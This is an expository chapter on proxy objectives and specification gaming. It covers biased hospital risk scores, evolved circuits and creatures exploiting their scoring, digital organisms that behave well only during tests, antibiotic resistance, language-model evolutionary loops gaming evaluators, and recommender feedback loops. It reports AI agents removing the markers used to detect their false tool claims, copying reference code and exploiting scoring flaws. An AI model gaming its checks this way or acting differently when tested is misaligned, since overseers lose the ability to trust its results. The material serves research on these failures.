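A proxy can fail even when nobody games it and the algorithm's outputs do not change the data it learns from. This happened with an algorithm that hospitals and insurers in the United States used to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more.

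*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's scores, together with insurance claims and medical records, for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

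At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The algorithm predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distance from care and distrust of doctors. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the costs themselves understated how ill Black patients were compared with White patients.

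The researchers estimated the effect with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which no algorithm could have known beforehand, so it probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve.

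In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same kind of data but changed the label, which is the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the original finding in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced Black patients' excess illness, relative to White patients with the same score, by 84%.

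The study measured who would be offered help, but not how much anyone's health worsened. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose. But training on a new label changed the disparity greatly, which is good evidence that the choice of objective caused most of it.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines this case to determine which facts about a patient such an algorithm should use. When the label is a proxy, adding information can improve the prediction of the proxy but worsen the prediction of the real goal. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool for comparing possible labels and finds that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, is enough to choose the least biased one. Both kinds of check require hospitals to have recorded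 illnesses as well as costs.

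## Exploits found by evolution and other blind search

People chose the hospital algorithm's misleading label, and a careful reviewer could have spotted the problem in advance. Evolutionary algorithms often find flaws that nobody has spotted, even though they contain no description of the task or its flaws.

### Vary, score, keep, repeat

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes one run of an evolutionary algorithm in detail. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a reconfigurable chip, whose wiring software can change, and let the algorithm control a corner of it containing 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The procedure was:

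1. Generate 50 random strings.
2. Load each string into the chip, play it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and score the circuit by how much its average output differs between the tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged. Fill the other 49 places with offspring of the current strings, favouring high scorers as parents, often combining two parents, and flipping about 2.7 bits per string.
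4. Go back to step 2.

The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. It made about 250,000 tests, far too few to try all of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings. It succeeded because small improvements earned slightly higher scores. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed. They scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave little credit for partial progress.

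The algorithm receives only a score for each string, with no description of how a circuit ought to work. If an unintended trick raises the score, strings that produce the trick leave more copies, and later mutations refine it just as they would refine a good design. The designer's assumptions restrict the search only if the designer builds them into the score or into what a string can specify.

Tricks are also often easier for a search to reach than honest solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprises from researchers who use these algorithms. In one, two researchers evolved robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design needs a delicate balance between the two wheels, but some of the robots spun their way to the light, because far more of the possible settings produce spinning. These robots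 did the task as intended, and at high speed they did it better than the textbook design. But when most of the high-scoring solutions within easy reach are cheats, the search tends to find a cheat for the same reason.

### Circuits that used the laboratory

Thompson's final circuit appeared to do the task perfectly, which many people had thought impossible. The chip had no clock, and a signal crosses one of its cells in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding them at constant values. Some that mattered had no wired path to the output, and he suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had intended its components to switch fully on or off, but the algorithm had no information about this and selected circuits by their physical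 behaviour.

The circuit was less fragile than later accounts suggest. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature conditions. According to Thompson, the chip's temperature varied over about 10°C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. It made errors when he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and when he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. On a different part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population was almost perfect there. The circuit could cope with roughly the range of conditions in which Thompson had tested it.

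Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, but some of the circuits in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) did not. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally set the timing. A random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score based only on the wave would have given the search no partial successes to improve. He therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was noise.

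Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves happened to stay steady for the two thousandths of a second that each test sampled. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. These circuits scored well because Layzell had added a reward for noise to get the search started.

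Other circuits in these experiments stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them or a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced a new sensor like the radio, because its programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences to include. The radio is a real example of the earlier point about solvers scored by a physical measurement.

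### Falling over and deleting the answers

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like movement, but they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to go further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

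Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and sometimes got motionless towers. He then scored how far a creature's initially lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and toppled head-first, so that the foot swung into the air. They scored almost ten times higher than the creatures that jumped.

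GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and it scores each program by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

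Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, giving programs a better score for causing less mechanical stress. The search soon found programs that applied an enormous force. The value was too large for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Such a program could be very dangerous if it controlled the brakes for a real landing.

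### Playing dead

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, cope with mutations. He also wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster, so his system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

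Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms passed the test by stopping replication when they received those inputs, and they replicated quickly everywhere else. He changed the test to use random inputs like those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a chance of passing. Ofria succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

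The organisms did not have to predict anything about the test or what would follow from failing it. Mutants that happened to stop on those inputs survived, and other fast mutants did not. A system can therefore behave well during tests and badly otherwise without containing any information about people or tests. An observer could easily mistake this for deception. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, compares the organisms' behaviour to an incident in which the language model Claude 3 Opus remarked that a sentence in a document might be there to test it. It also describes the behaviour as expressing an understanding of the test, which claims too much, because selection could produce the behaviour without any understanding.

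### How much damage these exploits did

The laboratory exploits did very little harm. They wasted researchers' time, and one group of physicists ended a collaboration after an algorithm repeatedly proposed physically impossible solutions, including a molecule with all its carbon atoms in the same place. Researchers usually inspected the winning design before anyone relied on it, and most of the bad candidates existed only in a simulator.

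These collections also cannot show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. They do say that a mismatch between the score and the researcher's intention is probably the most common way these algorithms surprise people.

A case from reinforcement learning, which also works by trial and error, came closer to physical damage. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller that kept the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine, and the physicists who ran it asked the researchers not to use that strategy again because they feared something would break. The researchers then retrained the controller without access to those coils.

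### Antibiotic resistance

The large harm from blind selection comes from natural evolution. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by the same steps as in Thompson's experiment. The random changes are errors in copying DNA, and the score is whether the bacteria survive the drug.

Bacteria are so numerous that even rare mutations are likely to occur. Suppose that one cell division in 100 million produces a mutation that defeats a drug, and that an infection has grown to a billion cells. About ten such mutations will have occurred before the patient takes the first dose. The drug then kills the mutants' competitors. If a second drug requires a different mutation that is just as rare, only about one cell in 10¹⁶ will have both, which is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Selection cannot favour one mutation first, because the other drug still kills the cell. But bacteria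 can also pass genes to each other, and a single piece of DNA can carry resistance to several drugs.

Chemists and doctors plan ahead, but bacteria have often evolved resistance to their drugs anyway. Meticillin was introduced around 1960 to treat strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resisted penicillin, and strains that resisted meticillin appeared within about two years. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that deaths attributable to meticillin-resistant strains rose from 57,200 in 1990 to 130,000 in 2021. It estimates that deaths attributable to resistance to carbapenems, which doctors often hold in reserve, rose from 127,000 to 216,000 over the same period.

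They estimate that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 across all the bacteria and drugs they studied, meaning that these people would have lived if drugs had worked against their infections. About 4.71 million people, including those 1.14 million, died with a resistant infection that contributed to their death. The estimates rely heavily on statistical models because many countries have little data. *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026), by the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries. The study attributed a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections to resistance than the models had.

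The World Health Organization was still using the 2021 estimates in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). It estimates that resistance could cause about 39 million deaths by 2050. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now attributes 50,800 deaths a year to the resistance threats it tracks, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026).

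Using fewer antibiotics weakens selection for resistance, but probably not enough to solve the problem soon. Benjamin Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use with resistance across 114 countries. They estimate that 10% lower use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths a year, about 3% of the 2021 total. Because the study compares whole countries, it cannot establish that lower use would cause the reduction. Naghavi and colleagues forecast much larger gains from better care. Treating severe infections well and giving more people access to suitable antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group, could prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance.

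It is debatable whether natural selection belongs in the same class as trading programs and news feeds, since nobody built it or chose its objective. That objective isn't written down anywhere and can change as the population changes. Among side-blotched lizards, for example, three throat colours become common in turn because each does well against one of the others, so the population cycles instead of improving on any fixed measure.

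A hospital that relies heavily on one drug is a simpler case. The drug selects for bacteria that can grow despite it. That criterion stays the same for years, and the bacteria steadily get better at meeting it. This process fits the definition of an optimizer used here, which requires neither a designer nor a written objective. Antibiotic resistance shows that a process with no foresight can kill people on a very large scale and repeatedly overcome planned efforts to stop it.

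Bacterial evolution is much weaker evidence about software. Bacteria copy themselves, exist in enormous numbers and already live in human bodies, whereas Thompson could have stopped his circuits from evolving by switching off his computer. Sims could also rewrite his scoring rule, while doctors can only change the conditions in which bacteria grow.

### Language models in the loop

Random changes usually break a computer program, so researchers began to have language models write the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this to a method called Evolution through Large Models. The rest of the evolutionary loop stays much the same. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a user supplies a program, marks the part that may change, and writes a scoring procedure. Language models propose edits, the procedure scores the results, and the system keeps the high-scoring ones as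 starting points for further edits. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) works through a geometry example and notes that nothing in the loop depends on geometry.

These hybrids often game their evaluators. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, calls this a frequent failure. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a quantity that would track progress through a geometric procedure. Early candidates exploited a count of the objects the procedure had created so far, which reveals how long it has been running but nothing about the geometry. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), some loopholes arose because the scoring code checked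 only separate points for a condition that had to hold everywhere.

Such exploits have also distorted published results. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built a system that evolves fast code for graphics chips, but a flaw in the scoring inflated its first results. When *EvoEngineer* (2025) tested the released programs, the typical speed fell from 1.13 times that of the original code to 0.82 times, and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the company had not released its original testing scripts. The method still worked with the flaw fixed, and a new run reached 1.10 times the speed of the original code.

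Some researchers now evolve AI agents. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test score. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which modify their own code to produce new agents. One experiment aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent scored well by removing the markers used to detect these claims, although it had been instructed not to change them. A later system, Hyperagents, also lets agents edit the procedure that makes the changes.

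### Which part supplied the exploit

A hybrid system combines blind search with a general reasoner, so its exploits are evidence about narrow optimizers only if the blind search found them. The evidence on whether it did is mixed.

Several exploits seem to have needed the model's knowledge. A random mutation is very unlikely to redefine the length of a list in working code. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models can improve the software around other agents, had to guard against models that looked up the benchmark's answers online, and against attempts to get around that safeguard. A program that knows nothing of benchmarks or the web would not do this. There is less direct evidence in the *Darwin Godel Machine* experiment, where gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the code that checked them. Selection uses only the score, so seeing the code could help only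 the part that proposes changes.

Selection can also account for much of what a search finds when a language model writes the candidates. Rainbow Teaming evolves prompts that make a language model produce unsafe answers, which a second model scores. Dharna and colleagues report that the loop drifted towards prompts so strange that the scoring model began to label safe answers as unsafe. The loop would have kept such prompts whether or not the model that wrote them had any information about the scorer. Alex Novikov, who worked on DeepMind's FunSearch, credits that system's mathematical discoveries to repeated small improvements in code, because the language models of the time had no advanced knowledge of the problem.

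ACES, which generates programming puzzles, is harder to classify. One language model wrote each puzzle to require certain skills, and another judged which skills the puzzle needed. In a test that started with three puzzles, the writer added comments listing skills that its simple code did not use, and the labeller counted those skills as needed. Dharna and colleagues call this lying. But the system had prompted the writer for those skills, so the comments may have described the puzzle it was supposed to write. ACES then kept the mislabelled puzzles because they filled empty places in its collection.

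Exploits also appear without an evolutionary loop. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model that learned to write graphics-chip code by reinforcement learning. It sometimes copied the reference program it was supposed to replace, or wrapped broken code so that the reference program would run when that code failed. This shows that exploits do not require an archive of candidates, but they may still require selection, since reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever scores well. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) removes selection between attempts too, and finds that repeatedly asking a model for independent solutions often matches evolutionary search with a fraction of the compute. This suggests that the model accounts for much of evolutionary search's success, but does not establish how many of the exploits come from the model.

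A direct test would run the same loop on the same flawed score, first with random mutations and then with a language model, and count the exploits in each case. Until someone runs that test, the most plausible account is that the language model makes more kinds of exploits possible and the loop multiplies the ones that raise the score. For example, GenProg could delete a file of answers by chance, but it could not search the web for them.

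The model and the search loop contribute to exploits in different ways, so they call for different defences. Hiding the scoring code limits what the model can exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) limits how far the loop can spread exploits by having a separate agent inspect each high scorer and barring suspected cheats from becoming parents. Otherwise, one candidate with an inflated score can take over the whole population. Neither defence fixes the score itself. AlphaEvolve's users had an agent check for known loopholes before each run. It caught many, but new ones still commonly appeared once the search began.

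## Recommender systems that change the people they learn from

A recommender system chooses and orders what each user sees, and it scores its choices by how users react. Those choices can change how users react later, whereas an evolutionary search can send a flawed scoring program a million candidates without changing the program. A recommender system could therefore alter its users' interests over many months even if it predicts only their next click. Simulations show how this could happen, but it is much harder to find out how often it happens on real platforms and how much harm results.

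### How a feed chooses posts

When someone opens a social media app, the system first selects a set of candidates from a pool of posts. Twitter, now called X, said in 2023 that it picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's model predicted ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's model reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

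The system multiplies each predicted chance by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The choice of weights can completely change the order. In January 2018 Facebook began to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like was then worth 1 point, a plain reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. With those weights, two invented posts might score as follows:

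| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a substantial comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 0.5% | 0.20 × 1 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.35 |
| Political accusation | 8% | 2% | 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.68 |

The photo would score much higher than the accusation if only likes counted, but the accusation scores almost twice as high because a few more people will argue about it.

Finally, the system records how users react to posts, but only the posts it shows them, and the company regularly retrains the model on these records. This creates a feedback loop because the system's outputs affect its later training data. If it stops showing a user posts about astronomy, it also stops getting evidence that the user might like them. This can narrow a feed even if the user's interests stay the same, and the effect is stronger if the feed changes those interests too.

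### A loop with two interests

A made-up example shows how far such a loop could go. Suppose that a user's interest in cooking is 0.50 and their interest in cycling is 0.48, where 0 is no interest and 1 is the strongest possible. The system shows only posts about the stronger interest. Each showing closes 1% of the gap between that interest and 1, while the other interest fades by 1%. After n showings:

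cooking = 1 − 0.50 × 0.99ⁿ

cycling = 0.48 × 0.99ⁿ

The user starts out almost equally interested in both subjects but ends up interested mainly in one. The two interests are at about 0.70 and 0.29 after 50 showings, and about 0.82 and 0.18 after 100.

The loop can also turn a wrong recommendation into a correct one. If the system wrongly began with cycling, two showings would put cycling ahead, at 0.4903 against 0.4900, and cycling would then be the correct recommendation.

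If a user's chance of clicking equals their interest, the click rate rises from 50% to 82% over the 100 showings. The system would appear to the company to be steadily improving, although it had learned nothing new about the user.

This is an illustration, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The system always shows the stronger interest. If it alternated between the two, both would stay close to 0.50.
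- Every showing strengthens an interest, even if the user disliked the post, and the user never gets bored.
- An interest fades whenever the system shows something else, as if the user had no friends who cycled and no bicycle.
- The rate of 1% is arbitrary. At 0.01%, the same change would take about 10,000 showings.

### When interests run to extremes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies the same mechanism with fewer assumptions. It represents a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall without limit, and calls the interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. To separate the user's role from the system's, the paper first considers a system that shows a single item forever. It uses "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest, and "filter bubble" for the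 system's narrow selection.

If a recommender shows a user the same item forever, the user's interest in it will eventually pass any limit, high or low, as long as interest above some level always has some chance of rising and interest below that level always has some chance of falling. This is a weak result, because an interest that nearly always returned to normal could still pass any limit on very rare occasions. To prove that interest goes to an extreme and stays there, Jiang and colleagues also assume that a strong interest grows on average with each showing and that a strong dislike deepens. The first of these assumptions fails for someone who tires of a subject after seeing it too often.

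The paper then simulates a user who sees five items at a time for 5,000 rounds and is more likely to click on items of greater interest. With items that reinforce themselves, a click raises interest slightly and a showing without a click lowers it. The user's interests moved to extremes fastest when the system picked the items whose showings changed the user most, a strategy that also maximized clicks in the long run. The next fastest was a system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top five, followed by two standard algorithms that had to learn the interests by experiment. Random selection was slowest.

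A more accurate recommender can therefore speed up the feedback loop. Adding random recommendations may not help, because they can reveal which items reinforce themselves most strongly. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding new items at a steady rate and limiting how often a user sees each one. A news site already does this with individual stories, but the limit would be harder to apply to topics, because it can publish a new story about crime every day.

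*Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends this analysis to users whose interests also shift at random. According to the paper, nobody yet has a full account of when such loops arise. A more basic gap, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, is that designers usually don't know how real people's interests change. In their model, the user's psychology determines whether interests become extreme, and the recommender mainly affects how quickly.

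### Selection for changing users

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that shows the items a user is most likely to click changes the user as a side effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask whether training could favour a recommender because it changes its users. A system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, for example by driving away people with unpredictable tastes.

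A myopic recommender, one that gets credit only for the next click, should ignore this second possibility, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They test whether it stays hidden with a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Score for defecting now | Score for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
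| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and costs a full point in the next. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 points per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. A myopic learner should still defect every time, because its objective counts only the current round.

Myopic learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each one's learning rule was still myopic. A learner that happened to be cooperating benefited from its own earlier cooperation, so it scored well and the procedure copied it. This outer selection works much as it did on Ofria's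 digital organisms.

Even without the outer loop, a Q-learning program set to ignore future rewards failed the test in three of five runs and cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its scores came mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which scores 0, and defecting after defecting, which scores −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards is evidently not enough to make it act myopically.

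Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site where seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, and it made the users' interests and the make-up of the audience change faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. But at equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

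This simulation shows that selection can exploit users' tendency to change, if they have one. It does not show that real readers have this tendency, because the designers built it into the simulated users. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the exploitation by rotating the recommenders among separate copies of the environment, so that the changes each one made would benefit a competitor. This worked well in the game but not on the news site.

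Real companies also have an outer loop, in which they test versions of a feed on different groups of users and keep the version that brings the most people back. If each group stays with one version for weeks, a version that makes people use the app more habitually will look better, and its engineers may never learn why. Whether this has changed users much is unknown, because ordinary product tests measure how much people use the app, not whether their tastes or habits have changed for the worse.

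A recommender shaped by outer selection can give up clicks now for more later, as the cooperating learners gave up points, without predicting anything about the future. This differs from planned manipulation, in which a system chooses a post because it predicts that the post will make the user easier to please next month.

### What engagement ranking promotes

Several studies have compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

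The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Reading them made people feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues also asked whether users wanted to see tweets like these. Users preferred the ranked tweets slightly overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so engagement is a poor proxy for what users say they want from political tweets.

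What users say they want has problems of its own. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. (Researchers have since proposed better ranking objectives, which come up under alignment methods.)

The study covers a single point in time, and its volunteers were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. People also read a feed differently when they have to answer questions about every tweet. But the study compared different feeds for the same person, so differences in who chooses to use Twitter cannot explain the result.

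In 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts, saying the change would bring friends and family closer together. In 2019 two of its researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had increased the negative share of its posts from half to 80%, which the team attributed to the new ranking. If that is right, the ranking's objective changed what people wrote as well as which posts readers saw. An experiment on individual readers would miss the effect on what people wrote. But the estimate is the party's own, and political parties have other reasons to attack each other.

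The evidence is better for one of Facebook's ranking weights. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, starting in 2017. After the company cut that weight to zero in 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were as active as before.

Ranked feeds can show more uncivil content than chronological feeds but less content from untrustworthy sources. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that posts with uncivil content fell by 43% on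 Facebook, from an estimated 3.2% of the feed. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook, from 2.6%, and by 22.1% on Instagram, from 1.3%.

During the experiment, in early November 2020, Meta also introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures to push down unreliable election news, according to an analysis by Chhandak Bagchi, Przemek Grabowicz and colleagues described in Courthouse News. They estimate that the new algorithm cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The experiment therefore partly compared a chronological feed with an unusually strict version of Facebook's ranking, so the 68.8% figure may overstate how well the normal version filtered out unreliable sources.

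### Hostile posts and hostile feelings

Even if ranking promotes hostile posts, those posts might not make readers more hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether they do, without X's cooperation, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the final version of which is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their outcome was affective polarization, or dislike of people who support the opposing party.

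A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model scored the political posts on eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile. At the start, hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added extra ones for others, while control groups kept their original feeds. The study ran during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people finished it.

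Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Change to the feed | Participants | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved hostile posts down | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Added hostile posts | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

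The experiment randomly assigned what people saw, so it is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility. The size of the effect is much less certain, since both intervals nearly reach zero. Adding a few posts also had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, which is odd. One possible reason is that the inserted posts agreed with the reader's own politics, so they may have been more persuasive than the average hostile post. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it could not show whether the change in warmth lasted.

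This result doesn't show that X's own algorithm polarizes people by the same amount, because the researchers used their own ranking rule and removed far more hostile material than a switch to a chronological feed would. They also found that hostile political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general received more than other posts. This finding is somewhat at odds with the results from Twitter in 2023, and it suggests that how much engagement ranking favours hostility depends on the platform and the year.

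### Turning the algorithm off and on

To measure the effect of a platform's ranking, researchers have to turn it off for some people or on for others. Guess and colleagues replaced it with a chronological feed for some people. They had expected this to reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarization, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months.

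This is strong evidence against the idea that a feed's ranking keeps people angry from day to day, so that they would calm down soon after it stopped. It is weaker evidence that ranking never had an effect, because the participants had used ranked feeds before the study and the people they followed were still posting for an audience with ranked feeds. Because of the emergency measures, Guess and colleagues also tested Facebook's normal ranking for only part of the study.

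Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning the ranking on and turning it off. They randomly assigned active US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, and half of that group switched to the ranked feed.

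Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who did not:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

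On an index of all the policy and news questions, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization, party loyalty or life satisfaction. It also found no significant effect on the opinions of people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one.

This asymmetry may arise because the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow. People who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off still follows the accounts it led them to, so a feed can have lasting effects that an experiment like the one on Facebook would not detect.

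In this explanation, the feedback loop works through the list of accounts a person follows and doesn't require anyone's personality to change. Because that list is public, the loop is also easier to check than one that depends on the interests in a simulation. But the two groups may differ in ways that the researchers could not measure. For example, people who had chosen a chronological feed might react more strongly to a ranked one. Only 1,206 participants started with a chronological feed, which limits how precisely the study can estimate the effect.

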